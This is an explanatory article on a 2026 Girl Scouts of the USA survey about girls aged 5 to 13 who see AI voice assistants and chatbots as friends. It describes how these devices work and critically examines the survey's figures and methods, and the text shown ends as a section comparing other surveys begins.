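# The Girl Scouts survey of 2026 on girls who see AI devices as friends

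## Which AI devices do young girls use?

Girl Scouts of the USA (2026) reported on May 12 that 65% of girls who use voice-assisted devices see them as a friend. Among girls aged 11 to 13, 51% said they had asked AI for help when they felt sad, anxious or lonely.

Girl Scouts of the USA is a nonprofit youth organization that Juliette Gordon Low founded in 1912. School-age girls join local troops led by adult volunteers, where they camp, earn badges for practical skills and sell the cookies most Americans know the organization for. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists more than 1 million girl members, 650,000 adult members and 77,000 troops, with 111 local councils. The report's list of partners includes Google, which helped build a collection of online advice on children's digital well-being, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Google and Amazon also make products that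 the girls in the survey described. The organization describes those girls only as US girls aged 5 to 13, so they may not all have been Girl Scouts.

### Assistants, chatbots, companions and toys

The two headline figures concern different technologies. For the first, the Fortune article *Girls say AI is a smarter tutor, a funnier comedian* (Gioino, 2026) gives Alexa, Siri and Google Home as examples. These are voice assistants, software that answers spoken requests through a speaker, phone or other device. The second figure is about "AI", a much broader category.

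A chatbot is a program that holds an open-ended conversation, usually in text. ChatGPT is the best-known example. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing personal relationship, often with its own name and personality, like the invented characters on Character.AI. A girl who tells ChatGPT about her day every evening is using a general-purpose chatbot as a companion. Researchers often study the two together. *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth*, an October 2026 research summary from Children and Screens, covers both under the name "social AI".

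A typical AI toy is a stuffed animal or small robot with a microphone and a loudspeaker, connected over the internet to a language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots. The child talks to it aloud, as she would to Alexa, and the language model generates the replies. Like an AI companion, the toy has a name and personality. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rates the risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" and that of Google's chatbot for children under 13 "High".

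### From the wake word to the answer

When a girl in a kitchen asks, "Alexa, how far away is the moon?", the speaker's microphone is already on. A small program on the device checks the incoming sound only for the wake word, by comparing the last moment of audio with a stored pattern. If the match is close enough, the device starts recording the request and usually sends it to the company's servers. Requiring a closer match makes it less likely that a word on television will wake the speaker, but more likely that the girl will have to repeat herself. Google lets households adjust this sensitivity for its wake phrase, "Hey Google".

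Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text. It looks for the words most likely to have produced those sounds, considering which words tend to occur together, so it chooses "moon" over "moan". The system may also compare the voice with those that household members have registered. If it recognizes a child's voice, it can apply that child's restrictions to whatever comes next.

Next the system produces a reply in text, either by choosing a prepared one or by generating a new one. Speech synthesis software turns that text into a voice, and the speaker plays it. On older devices the exchange usually ended there, and the girl had to say the wake word again to continue. Google now offers a setting that keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer so that a child can keep talking, as *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* explains.

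### From prepared to generated replies

Until 2025, the mainstream assistants mostly replied by matching each request to a function that programmers had written for that kind of request. "Set a timer for ten minutes" matched the timer function, which had a blank for the length of time. A question about the weather triggered a lookup, and the software put the result into a ready-made sentence. It picked jokes from a list. When nothing matched, it apologized or read out a passage from a website.

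Some of Alexa's replies to children are still friendly but generic. According to Amazon, a child who remembers to say thank you in its children's mode may hear "Thanks for asking so nicely!"

A language model, by contrast, is trained on large amounts of text to produce fitting replies. It calculates a likely next piece of a word from the conversation so far and from company instructions that the user does not see, adds that piece to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. If a girl says that Maya would not sit with her at lunch, the reply can mention Maya and lunch and include a question about what happened next. Nobody at the company wrote that reply or checked it beforehand. The company can influence such replies through training, instructions and filters, but it cannot read them all in advance, as it could with a list of jokes.

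The model still needs ordinary software for practical tasks. In an announcement updated in July 2026, Amazon (2025) describes its new assistant, Alexa+, as a set of language models connected to "experts". Each expert is a set of systems and instructions for one type of task, such as controlling the lights or booking a table.

Alexa+ reached the general public first. Amazon announced it in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in the United States on February 4, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). It costs $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for Amazon Prime members. Customers can set its personality to Brief, Chill, Sweet or Sassy. Amazon itself refers to the assistant as "she" and compares a conversation with it to "engaging with an insightful friend".

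Google is replacing Google Assistant on home speakers and displays with Gemini for Home, which uses the same family of models as its Gemini chatbot. Google's *Gemini for Home* describes the old assistant as "a transactional tool, not a collaborative partner". The new one began to reach American homes in late October 2025, according to Thurrott (2026), a technology news site. Google still labels it early access, and households have to opt in and cannot switch back afterward.

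Apple came last, announcing Siri AI, a version of Siri rebuilt on its own language models, on June 8, 2026 (Apple, 2026). According to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), it reached the public on that date with the new iPhone software, and Apple had used Google's Gemini models in training it. Apple planned the first release as a test version for devices set to English. Siri AI needs fairly recent hardware, such as an iPhone 15 Pro or later. Apple's June list of supported products does not include its HomePod smart speaker.

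These dates affect how to read the 65%. The polling firm Wakefield Research questioned the girls between March 5 and March 19, 2026, when Alexa+ had been open to all Americans for about a month. Google did not allow children's accounts on Gemini for Home until March 31, although a girl whose home had already switched could have talked to it before then, since it answers everyone in the house. Siri AI was still six months from release. So the girls who had Siri in mind were describing the old Siri, and many of the others were probably describing assistants that worked largely from prepared replies. Girls asked the same question in December 2026 would be describing noticeably more talkative products.

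### How children under 13 reach them

The family smart speaker is the easiest AI device for young girls to start using because it has no login screen and any child who can say the wake word can use it.

Companies prefer that parents register their children. On Google's shared speakers, a parent adds the child's Google account, and the child records her voice by reading a few phrases aloud. If she can't read yet, Google suggests that the parent whisper the phrases into her ear, away from the microphone. She can then ask questions, play games and listen to stories. If the household has moved to Gemini for Home, she talks to Gemini. Google always filters its answers to registered children. It also filters answers to unregistered voices by default, but the household can turn that filter off.

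Amazon sells speakers made for children, the Echo Dot Kids and the Echo Show 5 Kids, which come with a year of its children's content. ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids* describes other AI-powered devices for children that Amazon launched as it added generative AI to Alexa. It is less clear how much of Alexa+ is available on a child's profile, because Amazon's long description of the new assistant covers shopping, smart homes and restaurant bookings but not children's profiles.

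Apple requires children under 13 to have a Child Account, which turns on safeguards suited to their age and gives parents controls. Apple released additional child safety features on the same day as Siri AI, though its June announcement of the assistant sets no minimum age and does not mention Child Accounts. Apple's *Child Safety* acknowledges that a child using a device signed in to someone else's account may not have the same protections. This could happen when a seven-year-old borrows her mother's iPhone to talk to Siri.

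Chatbots have firmer age limits, at least in their terms of service. Most AI platforms set a minimum age of 13, according to *Is Google Gemini safe for under 13s?*, a guide from Qustodio, a company that sells parental-control software. Google is the big exception. In April 2025 it emailed parents that younger children with supervised accounts would soon be able to use the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025). Currently, a parent has to turn on the app in Family Link, Google's parental-control service, and supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom cannot use it at all. Children under 13 cannot start the app by saying "Hey Google", so on a phone they have to open it by hand.

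The children's version of Gemini has extra filters, some of which are meant to stop the chatbot from claiming to be a person or to have human emotions. Google admits that the filters are "not perfect" and asks parents to teach their child not to treat Gemini as a friend or tell it her secrets and personal troubles. Amazon's advertising for Alexa+ suggests the opposite, so a child with an Echo at home and Gemini on her tablet gets conflicting messages.

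Age limits do little to keep girls from using AI that is built into other products. Bonnie Barczykowski, the chief executive of Girl Scouts of the USA, told Fortune that girls also encounter AI on school-issued devices, in apps and through search engines, often without looking for it. A ten-year-old who types a homework question into a search engine may see a paragraph written by a language model above the links, even if she has never signed up for an AI service.

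It is harder to determine how many American children under 13 talk to voice assistants than how they get access to them. Amazon counts more than 600 million Alexa devices, but that includes devices in homes without children. In the survey, 51% of girls aged 5 to 13 reported using AI of any kind, not only voice assistants, at least once a day. That figure may leave out some conversations with Alexa because many families, Barczykowski said, have had voice assistants for so long that they may no longer think of them as AI.

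## What did the Girl Scouts survey find?

Wakefield gave one questionnaire to 1,000 girls aged 5 to 13 and another to 1,000 parents of girls that age. It also recruited extra Black and Hispanic girls so it could report their answers separately. Girl Scouts of the USA (2026) published thirteen percentages in a press release on May 12, and Gioino reported many more in Fortune the same day. Sarah Keating, the Girl Scouts' vice president of girl and volunteer experience, added two more in an interview published in June on the blog *Parenting Pointers* (2026).

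The three sources give the same percentages where they overlap, but they sometimes differ on what a percentage measures or which girls it describes. The table below lists the base as "girls" where the source gives no narrower group.

| What the girls answered | Share | Base as stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| See their voice-assisted devices as a friend | 65% | Girls who use such devices | Girl Scouts of the USA |
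| Think of AI companions or chatbots as friends | 62% | Unclear | Gioino |
| Have turned to AI when sad, upset, anxious or lonely | Two-thirds | "Those girls", apparently the 62% | Gioino |
| Have asked AI for help when sad, anxious or lonely | 51% | Girls aged 11 to 13 | Girl Scouts of the USA |
| Have asked AI for help when down or anxious | 47% | Girls who use AI | Gioino |
| Would turn to AI if a parent seemed too busy | 43% | Girls | Gioino |
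| Prefer AI for things they don't want to discuss with a parent | 27% | Girls | *Parenting Pointers* |
| Use AI at least once a day | 51% | Girls | Girl Scouts of the USA |
| Use AI every day, by age | 40%, 56%, 60% | Girls aged 5 to 7, 8 to 10, 11 to 13 | Gioino |
| Think AI is better than their parents at helping with homework | 47% | Girls (57% of Black girls) | Gioino |
| Prefer AI to their parents for music, show or movie recommendations | 50% | Girls | Gioino |
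| Think AI is better at entertaining them when they are bored | 48% | Girls | Gioino |
| Think AI is better at telling a funny joke | 48% | Girls | Gioino |
| Find it easy to tell whether what AI tells them is real or made up | 61% | Girls (69% at ages 11 to 13) | Gioino |
| Have had lessons or guidance on judging whether AI information is true | 42% | Girls | Girl Scouts of the USA |

### Devices and chatbots as friends

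The 65% covers only girls who use voice assistants, so it does not mean that 65% of all girls see AI as a friend. The release does not give the number of girls who don't use them. If 80% of the girls used a voice assistant, then 52% of all girls would see a device as a friend. If only half did, about 33% would.

The release's headline makes the misreading easier because it refers to "AI-Assisted Devices", which could also mean tablets with ChatGPT on them or talking toys. The text below it has "voice-assisted devices", which is almost certainly right. Gioino also refers to voice assistants, and the Spanish version on the Girl Scouts of the USA website has "dispositivos con asistente de voz" (devices with a voice assistant).

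The 62% figure for AI companions and chatbots does not appear in the release. It probably describes girls who use them, since a girl who has never talked to a chatbot would have little reason to call one a friend. But Gioino's sentence could also refer to all girls, or to the voice-assistant users in the sentence before it. If both percentages describe users, similar shares of girls saw Alexa and chatbots as friends, even though chatbots can follow a long conversation.

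### Asking AI for help when sad

The organization gives the 51% figure directly after the 65% figure and introduces it with the words "That reliance grows with age". The two figures come from different questions, and the organization has not published a figure for younger girls for either question.

If Gioino's 47% and the 51% both describe girls who use AI, about 45% of users aged 5 to 10 ask it for help when sad, only about six points below the older girls. If the 51% instead describes all girls aged 11 to 13, including those who never use AI, the rate among users rises more steeply with age. Either way, some girls seem to start asking AI for help when sad before they turn 11.

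Keating, in *Parenting Pointers*, describes the 47% differently. She applies it to "the surveyed girls" rather than to girls who use AI. She also writes that they "turn to" AI when they feel sad or anxious, which suggests regular use, while Gioino's wording, that they "have asked" for help, includes girls who did so only once.

Girls who see chatbots as friends seem more likely to ask AI for comfort. Suppose that the 62%, the two-thirds and the 47% all describe girls who use AI. Two-thirds of 62% is about 41%, which leaves only 6 of the 47 percentage points for girls who don't see chatbots as friends. About 15% of those girls would then ask AI for comfort, compared with two-thirds of the girls who do see chatbots as friends. This is a guess, because it isn't certain which girls each figure describes. Even if it is right, a girl may confide in a chatbot because she already likes it, or come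 to like it because it answered kindly when she was upset.

The 43% figure has a similar problem with wording. Gioino says these girls would turn to AI if they felt a parent was too busy to answer, while Keating says they do, and infers that many girls use AI because they feel they have no other option. The question may have been hypothetical, in which case it gives little support for that inference. Fewer girls, 27%, preferred AI for subjects they didn't want to raise with a parent, so a busy parent seems to matter more often than a wish for privacy.

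### Everyday use and judgement

The practical uses are about as common as the emotional ones. Around half of the girls rate AI above their parents for homework, entertainment, jokes and recommendations. But they were comparing AI only with their parents, so a nine-year-old who thinks Alexa tells better jokes than her father may still find her best friend funnier.

The release describes the girls' judgement more generously than Fortune does. It reports that 61% say they "can tell" whether AI-generated information is real, while Gioino and Keating both report that 61% say it is easy to tell. Nobody tested whether the girls could do it. Only 42% have had some teaching, so if both figures describe all girls, at least 19% find it easy although nobody has taught them how.

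### What the parents answered

All the percentages below describe parents of girls aged 5 to 13, except where the table names a smaller group.

| What the parents answered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Don't feel equipped to teach their children to use AI safely | 56% | Girl Scouts of the USA |
| Use AI themselves | 76% (fathers 86%, mothers 68%) | Gioino |
| Think their child uses AI at least once a day | 32% (fathers 38%, mothers 28%) | Gioino |
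| Think they are the first person their child looks to for advice | 92% | *Parenting Pointers* |
| Think it likely that their child at least occasionally asks chatbots for personal guidance | 44% | Gioino |
| Are uncomfortable with AI giving children mental health guidance | 54% | Girl Scouts of the USA |
| Are open to that idea but skeptical | 35% | Gioino |
| Worry that their child can't reliably tell fact from fiction when using AI | 71% | Girl Scouts of the USA |
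| See AI as helpful | 82% | Girl Scouts of the USA |
| See homework help as a benefit | 53% (Hispanic parents 61%) | Gioino |

In Gioino's wording, 82% of parents believe that AI can benefit their child "in some way". The figure sounds more like an endorsement in the release. A father who likes the help with spelling but distrusts everything else about AI would count towards the 82%, so that many parents can see a benefit even though 71% worry about fact and fiction.

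Parents appear to underestimate girls' daily AI use, reporting 32% against the girls' 51%. The release does not indicate whether the parents and girls came from the same families, so the gap may not reflect what parents know about their own daughters. Fathers came closer to the girls' figure than mothers did. They were also more likely to use AI themselves, which may help them notice girls' use.

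Keating sees another gap between the 92% of parents who think their child comes to them first and the 47% of girls who have asked AI for help, but both can be true, since a girl can go to a parent first and ask a chatbot afterward or on another day. Parents' guesses about personal conversations were also not far off, as 44% thought it likely that their child sometimes asked a chatbot for personal guidance. The questions differ, since "personal guidance" could include advice on what to wear, but the figures give little support to the idea that parents are unaware of this use.

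### How the organization reads the results

Barczykowski, the chief executive, concludes in the release that "girls are looking for connection wherever they can", and presents Girl Scout troops as a place to find it. She adds that technology can't replace a community that supports girls. She was more cautious when speaking to Gioino, describing the comparisons with parents as "less about 'replacing' parents" than about where girls find AI useful, engaging or responsive.

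The second reading fits the published answers better. None of them shows why a girl regards a device as a friend, and many of the things girls liked about AI had little to do with companionship. The girls who asked for help when lonely may well have wanted connection, but they may also have wanted a quick suggestion for cheering up.

Barczykowski's remark that families may no longer think of voice assistants as AI could also help explain the parents' 32%. A mother who thinks of Alexa as a kitchen timer could honestly say her daughter doesn't use AI every day, while the daughter, who asked Alexa for a story last night, says she does. Some of the gap would then come from different ideas of what AI is. The release doesn't define AI in a way that would settle this.

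The organization also describes "a widening gap" between girls' "fast-growing reliance on AI" and the guidance parents feel able to give. A single survey can show that older girls use AI more than younger ones, but not that the gap or girls' reliance on AI is growing over time. The organization's earlier releases on loneliness and screens contain no figures on AI use for comparison.

### The organization's other surveys of girls

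The organization had asked girls about loneliness before it asked about AI. In a Wakefield survey from March 2024, Girl Scouts of the USA (2024) found that nearly 70% of girls aged 5 to 13 experienced loneliness. The share rose with age, from 64% at ages 5 to 7 to 67% at 8 to 10 and 73% at 11 to 13. Confidence in tackling challenges fell across the same age groups, from 86% to 80% to 73%. About half of the girls said having a friend beside them encouraged them to try new things or talk to a new child.

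The two surveys together do not show that lonely girls are turning to AI. Wakefield questioned the girls two years apart, and the Girl Scouts have not published a comparison of AI use among lonely and less lonely girls. The 70% figure also does not show how often the girls felt lonely, so it may include many who seldom did.

The next survey, about screens, relates more directly to the girls who would ask AI when a parent is busy. Girl Scouts of the USA (2025) reported in December that 52% of girls had trouble getting a parent's attention because the parent was on the phone. Motherhood Moment's *Parenting Pointers* (2025), which reprints the survey's data sheet, gives 44% at ages 5 to 7, 64% at 8 to 10 and 50% at 11 to 13. Among the girls with this trouble, 57% felt they had to be online even when they didn't want to be, compared with 34% of the others. Fewer Black girls (45%) reported trouble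 getting a parent's attention.

In the survey, 56% named boredom as a reason for going online. Many girls also felt social pressure. Danielle Shockey, the Girl Scouts' chief experience officer, told Tamez-Robledo (2026), in *Digital Girlhood*, that a constant fear of missing out can deepen loneliness.

According to the data sheet, 58% of girls aged 5 to 7 went online every day in June 2025, as did 85% of those aged 8 to 10 and 91% of those aged 11 to 13. The share using AI daily in March 2026 was about two-thirds as high in every age group. Older girls may use AI more just because they are online more.

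Girl Scouts of the USA's *Most Girls Say Adulthood Feels Scary* (2026), released in April, draws on the same June 2025 survey and found that 54% of girls thought the idea of growing up was scary. As with loneliness, the share was lowest among the youngest girls, at 41%, compared with 62% at ages 8 to 10 and 60% at ages 11 to 13.

Girl Scouts of the USA published its broad national report, *State of the Girl 2026* (2026), on July 7, 2026, less than two months after the AI release. The report covers social media, cyberbullying and time online but has no findings on AI, probably because its Wakefield data date from 2024 and 2025. The tone had also changed, with Barczykowski objecting in the accompanying release (Girl Scouts of the USA, 2026) to "headlines that reduce [girls] to a problem".

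That report also changes which girls a figure covers and how a finding is worded. It gives 52% as the share of girls aged 5 to 7 who struggle for a parent's attention, but 52% was the result for all girls, and the figure for the youngest group was 44%. It also states that 65% of girls prefer creative activities to screens, while the 2024 release stated that 63% preferred them to spending all their time on screens. In Motherly's *My daughter wishes smartphones didn’t exist. New research says she’s not alone*, Keating explained that the question had girls pick from a list the activities they enjoyed more than watching TV or using a device.

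## How far can the numbers be trusted?

Nearly everything public about the survey's methods comes from three sentences at the end of the Girl Scouts of the USA release. The sample included 1,000 parents and 1,000 girls, "plus oversamples of 500 Black/African-American girls and 500 Hispanic girls", meaning extra recruits from those two groups. Wakefield emailed invitations, collected answers through online questionnaires between March 5 and March 19, 2026, and weighted the data "to ensure national representation".

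Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose 140 of the first 1,000 girls were Black, which is roughly their share of American children. With 500 more, Black girls would make up 640 of 2,000, or 32%, so each one's answers would have to count a little under half as much to bring their share back to 14%. The release does not list the traits Wakefield used for weighting. *State of the Girl 2026* lists age, race or ethnicity, and socioeconomic background for earlier surveys by Girl Scouts of the USA.

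Even the number of girls surveyed is uncertain. The word "plus" in the sample description suggests 2,000 in all. But in its April 2026 release on growing up, which drew on the 2025 survey, Girl Scouts of the USA (2026) describes an oversample "to a total sample size of 500" in each group, which would mean adding fewer than 500 girls to each. If the first 1,000 girls already included about 140 Black and 260 Hispanic girls, the total would be about 1,600. Tamez-Robledo took the 500s in the 2025 survey to be additional girls, so the wording is easy to read either way.

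The published dates of the 2025 survey also conflict. The April release lists June 3 to June 16, while the data sheet in *Parenting Pointers* lists March 19 to June 3. The 2024 survey began on March 19, so somebody may have edited an old note and missed a date. The discrepancy doesn't change any percentages, but it is a reason to trust the notes less.

### What is missing

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, publishes a checklist of what researchers should disclose with their results. The table compares the release with the July version of this checklist, *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), which dates from two months after the release.

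| What AAPOR asks for | What the release contains |
|---|---|
| Sponsor, pollster, population and dates | All four |
| Number of completed interviews | Yes, but with the unclear oversamples |
| Exact questions and answer options | Nothing |
| Whether the sample was random, and who supplied it | Nothing |
| Quotas and payments to respondents | Nothing |
| Languages offered | Nothing |
| How the pollster calculated the weights | Only the fact of weighting |
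| Checks for careless or fake answers | Nothing |
| A margin of error, or a reason for not giving one | Nothing |
| The survey's limitations | Nothing |

Two other missing details matter especially for this survey: the number of girls behind most of the percentages, and whether parents sat with their daughters while they answered.

Neither the Girl Scouts nor Wakefield appears to have published the questionnaire or the full tables. Fuller results exist, since Gioino and Keating both quoted figures that are not in the release. For the 2025 survey, the organization did circulate a data sheet with results by age and race, though without the questions. Publishing the Wakefield tables would be consistent with *State of the Girl 2026*, in which Girl Scouts of the USA tells others who hold data on young people that they have "a special responsibility to make data publicly available".

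The most serious gap is the missing question wording. A pollster could get 65% by asking "Do you see Alexa as a friend?" and counting the yeses, or by having girls choose "friend" from a list that also included "helper", "toy" and "machine". The yes-or-no question would probably produce a much higher number. One result from the 2025 survey may show how Wakefield writes questions for girls. In it, 85% said they looked up to others for what they can do, and 15% for how they look. Those add up to 100%, so the girls apparently had to pick one of two answers, without a "both" or "I don't know" option. If the friend question had the same form, even a girl who had never thought about it had to choose one answer or the other.

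### From users to all girls

The 65% covers only girls who use a voice assistant, so the share of all girls who see one as a friend depends on how many use one. If 70% did (an invented figure), 700 of every 1,000 girls would have answered the question, and 65% of 700 is 455. A headline writer could then have truthfully reported that fewer than half of all girls, 45.5%, see a voice assistant as a friend.

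The calculation assumes that only girls who use a voice assistant regard one as a friend. That is reasonable, though a girl who doesn't use one could still regard a relative's Alexa as a friend.

### Sampling error and the rise with age

A different 1,000 girls would have given slightly different percentages, even if Wakefield had done everything perfectly. For a random sample, statisticians can calculate how far off the result is likely to be:

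margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In the formula, p is the percentage written as a fraction, and n is the number of people who answered. The 1.96 sets the margin so that about 95 of every 100 random samples would give a result within that margin of the true percentage. For a result near 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points among 1,000 girls and 5.4 points among a third of them, such as girls aged 11 to 13. The margin is larger for the smaller group because a few unusual girls can shift its percentage more.

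Weighting widens the margins of error. AmeriSpeak is a panel of Americans recruited at random by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. One AmeriSpeak survey of 1,144 adults had a margin of 3.9 points after weighting, compared with 2.9 under the simple formula. If weighting had the same effect on the Girl Scouts survey, its margins of 3.1 and 5.4 points would increase to 4.2 and 7.2.

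These margins matter for the organization's statement that girls' "reliance grows with age". An estimated 45% of AI users aged 5 to 10 have asked AI for help when sad, compared with 51% of the oldest group. This estimate assumes that the 51% and the 47% for all ages both describe AI users, and that the three age groups are the same size. The three percentages must then add up to 141 (3 × 47), and subtracting 51 leaves 90 for the two younger groups, an average of 45%.

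It is a fair guess that the age groups in the whole sample are equal in size, because their daily-use figures of 40%, 56% and 60% average 52%, close to the 51% reported for all girls. Among AI users, older girls probably outnumber younger ones, but this makes little difference. If the number of users rose with age as steeply as daily use does, the average for the younger girls would be 44.5%.

The other assumption matters much more. If the 51% describes all girls aged 11 to 13 and, say, 85% of them use AI, then 60% of users that age have asked it for help when sad. Younger users would then average about 40%, a gap of about 20 points.

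If both figures describe AI users, chance alone could explain the six-point rise. With 333 older and 667 younger girls, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 6.6 points, before any allowance for weighting. Older girls clearly use AI more often, since the rise in daily use from 40% at ages 5 to 7 to 60% at ages 11 to 13 is far too large to be sampling error. It is uncertain whether the older girls who use AI are also more likely to bring it their troubles.

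### Who received the invitations?

All these margins assume a probability sample, in which every girl in the country had a known chance of selection. The Girl Scouts sample very probably came from the usual alternative, an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys, generally for small rewards. Email invitations are compatible with both methods, but random samples are expensive, especially for a group as narrow as girls aged 5 to 13, and pollsters who have paid for one tend to mention it.

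The invitations presumably went to adults, since few five-year-olds have an email address. The girls in the survey would then be the daughters of people who take surveys because they enjoy them or want the rewards.

The formula doesn't hold here, because nobody knows any girl's chance of being in the sample. OPRE (2024), a research office in the US Department of Health and Human Services, notes that people without internet access have no chance at all, and that they are probably a small part of a much larger group who would never join a panel. The polling company Gallup advises against online opt-in samples for subjects closely tied to internet access, and AI use is one. Leaving out people without internet access may do limited damage here, since *State of the Girl 2026* puts the share of American households with a smartphone at 96%. The larger worry is that parents who answer surveys on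 their phones may be more relaxed about their daughters' screen use than other parents are, which weighting by age and race would not fix.

Leaving out a margin of error is therefore easier to defend than the other omissions. AAPOR accepts a margin of error for an opt-in survey only with a detailed account of the statistical model behind it. Otherwise, the pollster should explain that the sample wasn't random and what this means for the results. In a conference talk, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) quoted older AAPOR guidance that an ordinary margin of error for such a sample "is misleading". Under the same guidance, pollsters should avoid calling these samples representative, so if this one was opt-in, the phrase "to ensure national representation" is too strong. The 3- and 5-point margins are still useful as minimums, since a survey with additional sources of error is unlikely to be more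 accurate than a random one of the same size.

The best evidence on how much less accurate opt-in samples are comes from surveys of adults. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three opt-in samples with three random ones, almost 30,000 people in all, who were asked the same questions in 2021. It checks their answers against 28 facts known from government records and surveys. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the random ones by 2.6, even after all six were weighted the same way. For Hispanic adults, the opt-in error averaged 10.8 points.

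Random samples have problems of their own. In the AmeriSpeak survey, the overall response rate was 7.7%.

### Bogus answers

Much of the error in opt-in surveys comes from what pollsters call bogus respondents, people who click through for the rewards without caring what they answer. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that Pew asked 11,114 adults in an opt-in survey four questions to which the true answer was almost always no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent answered yes to at least one question.

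Bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything. Before Pew removed the 18%, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions, and afterwards only 1% did. Bogus respondents also favor whichever answer comes first. Across 13 questions, moving an answer to the top raised its share by an average of seven percentage points before the removal and three after. Common checks, such as flagging people who finish too fast, miss most bogus respondents.

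In March 2024, Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* showed how inaccurate an opt-in poll can be. One such poll had found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same statement to a randomly recruited panel, 3% of that age group agreed.

The 65% is much less fragile than that, because it is already high. Suppose, pessimistically, that 18% of the answers to the friend question were bogus and that all of those were yes. To reach a total of 65%, 57% of the girls who answered genuinely would also have to have said yes, which is noticeably lower but still a majority. The same contamination would make an opinion held by 3% of people look like one held by 20%.

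The results for Hispanic girls need more caution. Bogus respondents often claim to belong to groups that pollsters are looking for, because this gets them into more surveys. In another Pew test, 24% of opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic also claimed a license to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of the others. Mercer stresses that this doesn't reflect on real Hispanic respondents. An adult who takes surveys for rewards could also invent a Hispanic daughter and answer for her.

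Software could also answer for her. A Pew Research Center *Q&A* published on the same day as the Girl Scouts survey warns in its introduction that some people now use AI to fake survey responses in bulk. Wakefield may have good defenses against all this, but the release doesn't describe any. Trap questions, such as whether the respondent has been to space, would help less with the girls themselves, since a six-year-old might sincerely say yes.

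### Can a five-year-old answer a questionnaire?

Researchers have surveyed children directly only since about 1990. In *Children as respondents in survey research*, Borgers, de Leeuw and Hox (2000) wrote that little was known about how to do it, and that researchers borrowed from child psychiatry and school testing or assumed that children answer like adults. Data quality generally improves with age. Older children are less likely to answer "don't know", and the order of the answer options affects them less. Many survey specialists put the lower limit for a standard questionnaire at around age seven, but the Girl Scouts survey included girls as young as five.

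Young children tend to agree when an adult asks them something, because the adult seems to have an answer in mind and yes usually pleases. They also answer questions that make no sense. Many children of five or six, asked whether milk is bigger than water, will pick an answer rather than object. They are likely to say yes if asked cheerfully whether Alexa is their friend.

Young children also take words literally. A six-year-old who hears "Do you turn to AI when you are sad?" may think the question is about physically turning around. Marek Fuchs, a survey researcher at the University of Kassel, notes that the youngest respondents are more likely to ignore context when interpreting a question. If the Wakefield questionnaire explained at the start what counted as AI, some of the girls may have forgotten the explanation a few questions later. Even girls who answered every question may not have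 understood them all. Fuchs mentions a study in which younger children skipped fewer questions than older ones when the answer scale was vague, which he links to their stage of development.

The daily-use figures also depend on memory. To answer "at least once a day", a girl has to think back over several days and judge what is usual, which is hard if she is still learning the days of the week. For that reason, the 40% figure for daily use at ages 5 to 7 is probably the least reliable of the three age figures.

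Many girls that young can't read a questionnaire either, so somebody, most likely a parent, probably read it to them. According to Conjointly's *Guidelines for conducting surveys with children*, the British market research industry requires a responsible adult's permission and expects the adult to stay on the premises. Those rules don't bind Wakefield, but American practice also involves parents. A mother's presence could push the answers either way. She might ask leading questions ("You love Alexa, don't you?"), or her daughter might not want to say in front of her that she prefers a chatbot for things she doesn't want to discuss with her mother, so the 27% who reported that preference could well be too low.

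These problems affect the two headline figures differently. The 65% appears to cover all ages from 5 to 13, and without a breakdown by age, nobody can tell how much of it comes from five-year-olds who tend to say yes. The 51% covers only girls aged 11 to 13, who can handle a questionnaire reasonably well if the questions are clear.

### The sponsor's interest

The release promotes Girl Scout troops, the organization's mental wellness patch and its digital literacy activities. Wakefield Research advertises itself as a leader in "PR polling", meaning surveys that clients commission to get press coverage, and says it knows "how to turn surveys into stories". On its website, it also promises research that avoids endless "maybes".

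A sponsor with a message can influence which questions the pollster asks, how it phrases them and which results reach the headline. That is a good reason to want the questionnaire, but not to assume that the girls' answers are wrong. The Girl Scouts organization did publish some figures that don't help its case, including the 82% of parents who see AI as helpful. Its partners also include Amazon's cloud business and Google, so not all of its interests favor raising alarm about AI.

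### The case for the survey

Wakefield asked the girls themselves. *Children and Adolescents as Respondents*, a study of how children answer survey questions, explains that researchers no longer consider parents' reports sufficient because children often know more about their own activities. If Wakefield had asked only parents, the estimate for daily AI use would have been 32% instead of 51%. Some of those 19 points may come from the girls' unreliable sense of time or from different ideas of what AI is, but parents are also unlikely to know about conversations they didn't hear.

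The survey also included ages that others leave out. Most of the outside figures in *State of the Girl 2026* on girls' mental health and social media use start at age 12 or 13. A survey that starts there can't show how eight-year-olds use chatbots, so a rough figure for girls that age is useful.

The oversamples also make the results for smaller groups more precise. With about 140 Black girls, the margin of error would be 8 points even for a random sample, and with 500 it is 4.4. On homework help, 57% of Black girls rated AI above their parents, compared with 47% of all girls. That difference would be hard to trust with 140 girls, but with 500 it is too large for random error alone to explain.

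The organization also used this pollster, age range and online method in 2024 and 2025. If it asks the friend question again in 2027, with the same wording and the same kind of sample, many of the biases described here should affect both results about equally, so the change from 65% would be more trustworthy than the 65% itself.

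## Do other surveys find the same?

Other surveys also find that many children talk to AI about their feelings, though most report a smaller share than the Girl Scouts survey. Their figures for daily use are far lower. None of the surveys below measured whether children see a voice assistant as a friend, so they can't directly confirm or contradict the 65% figure.

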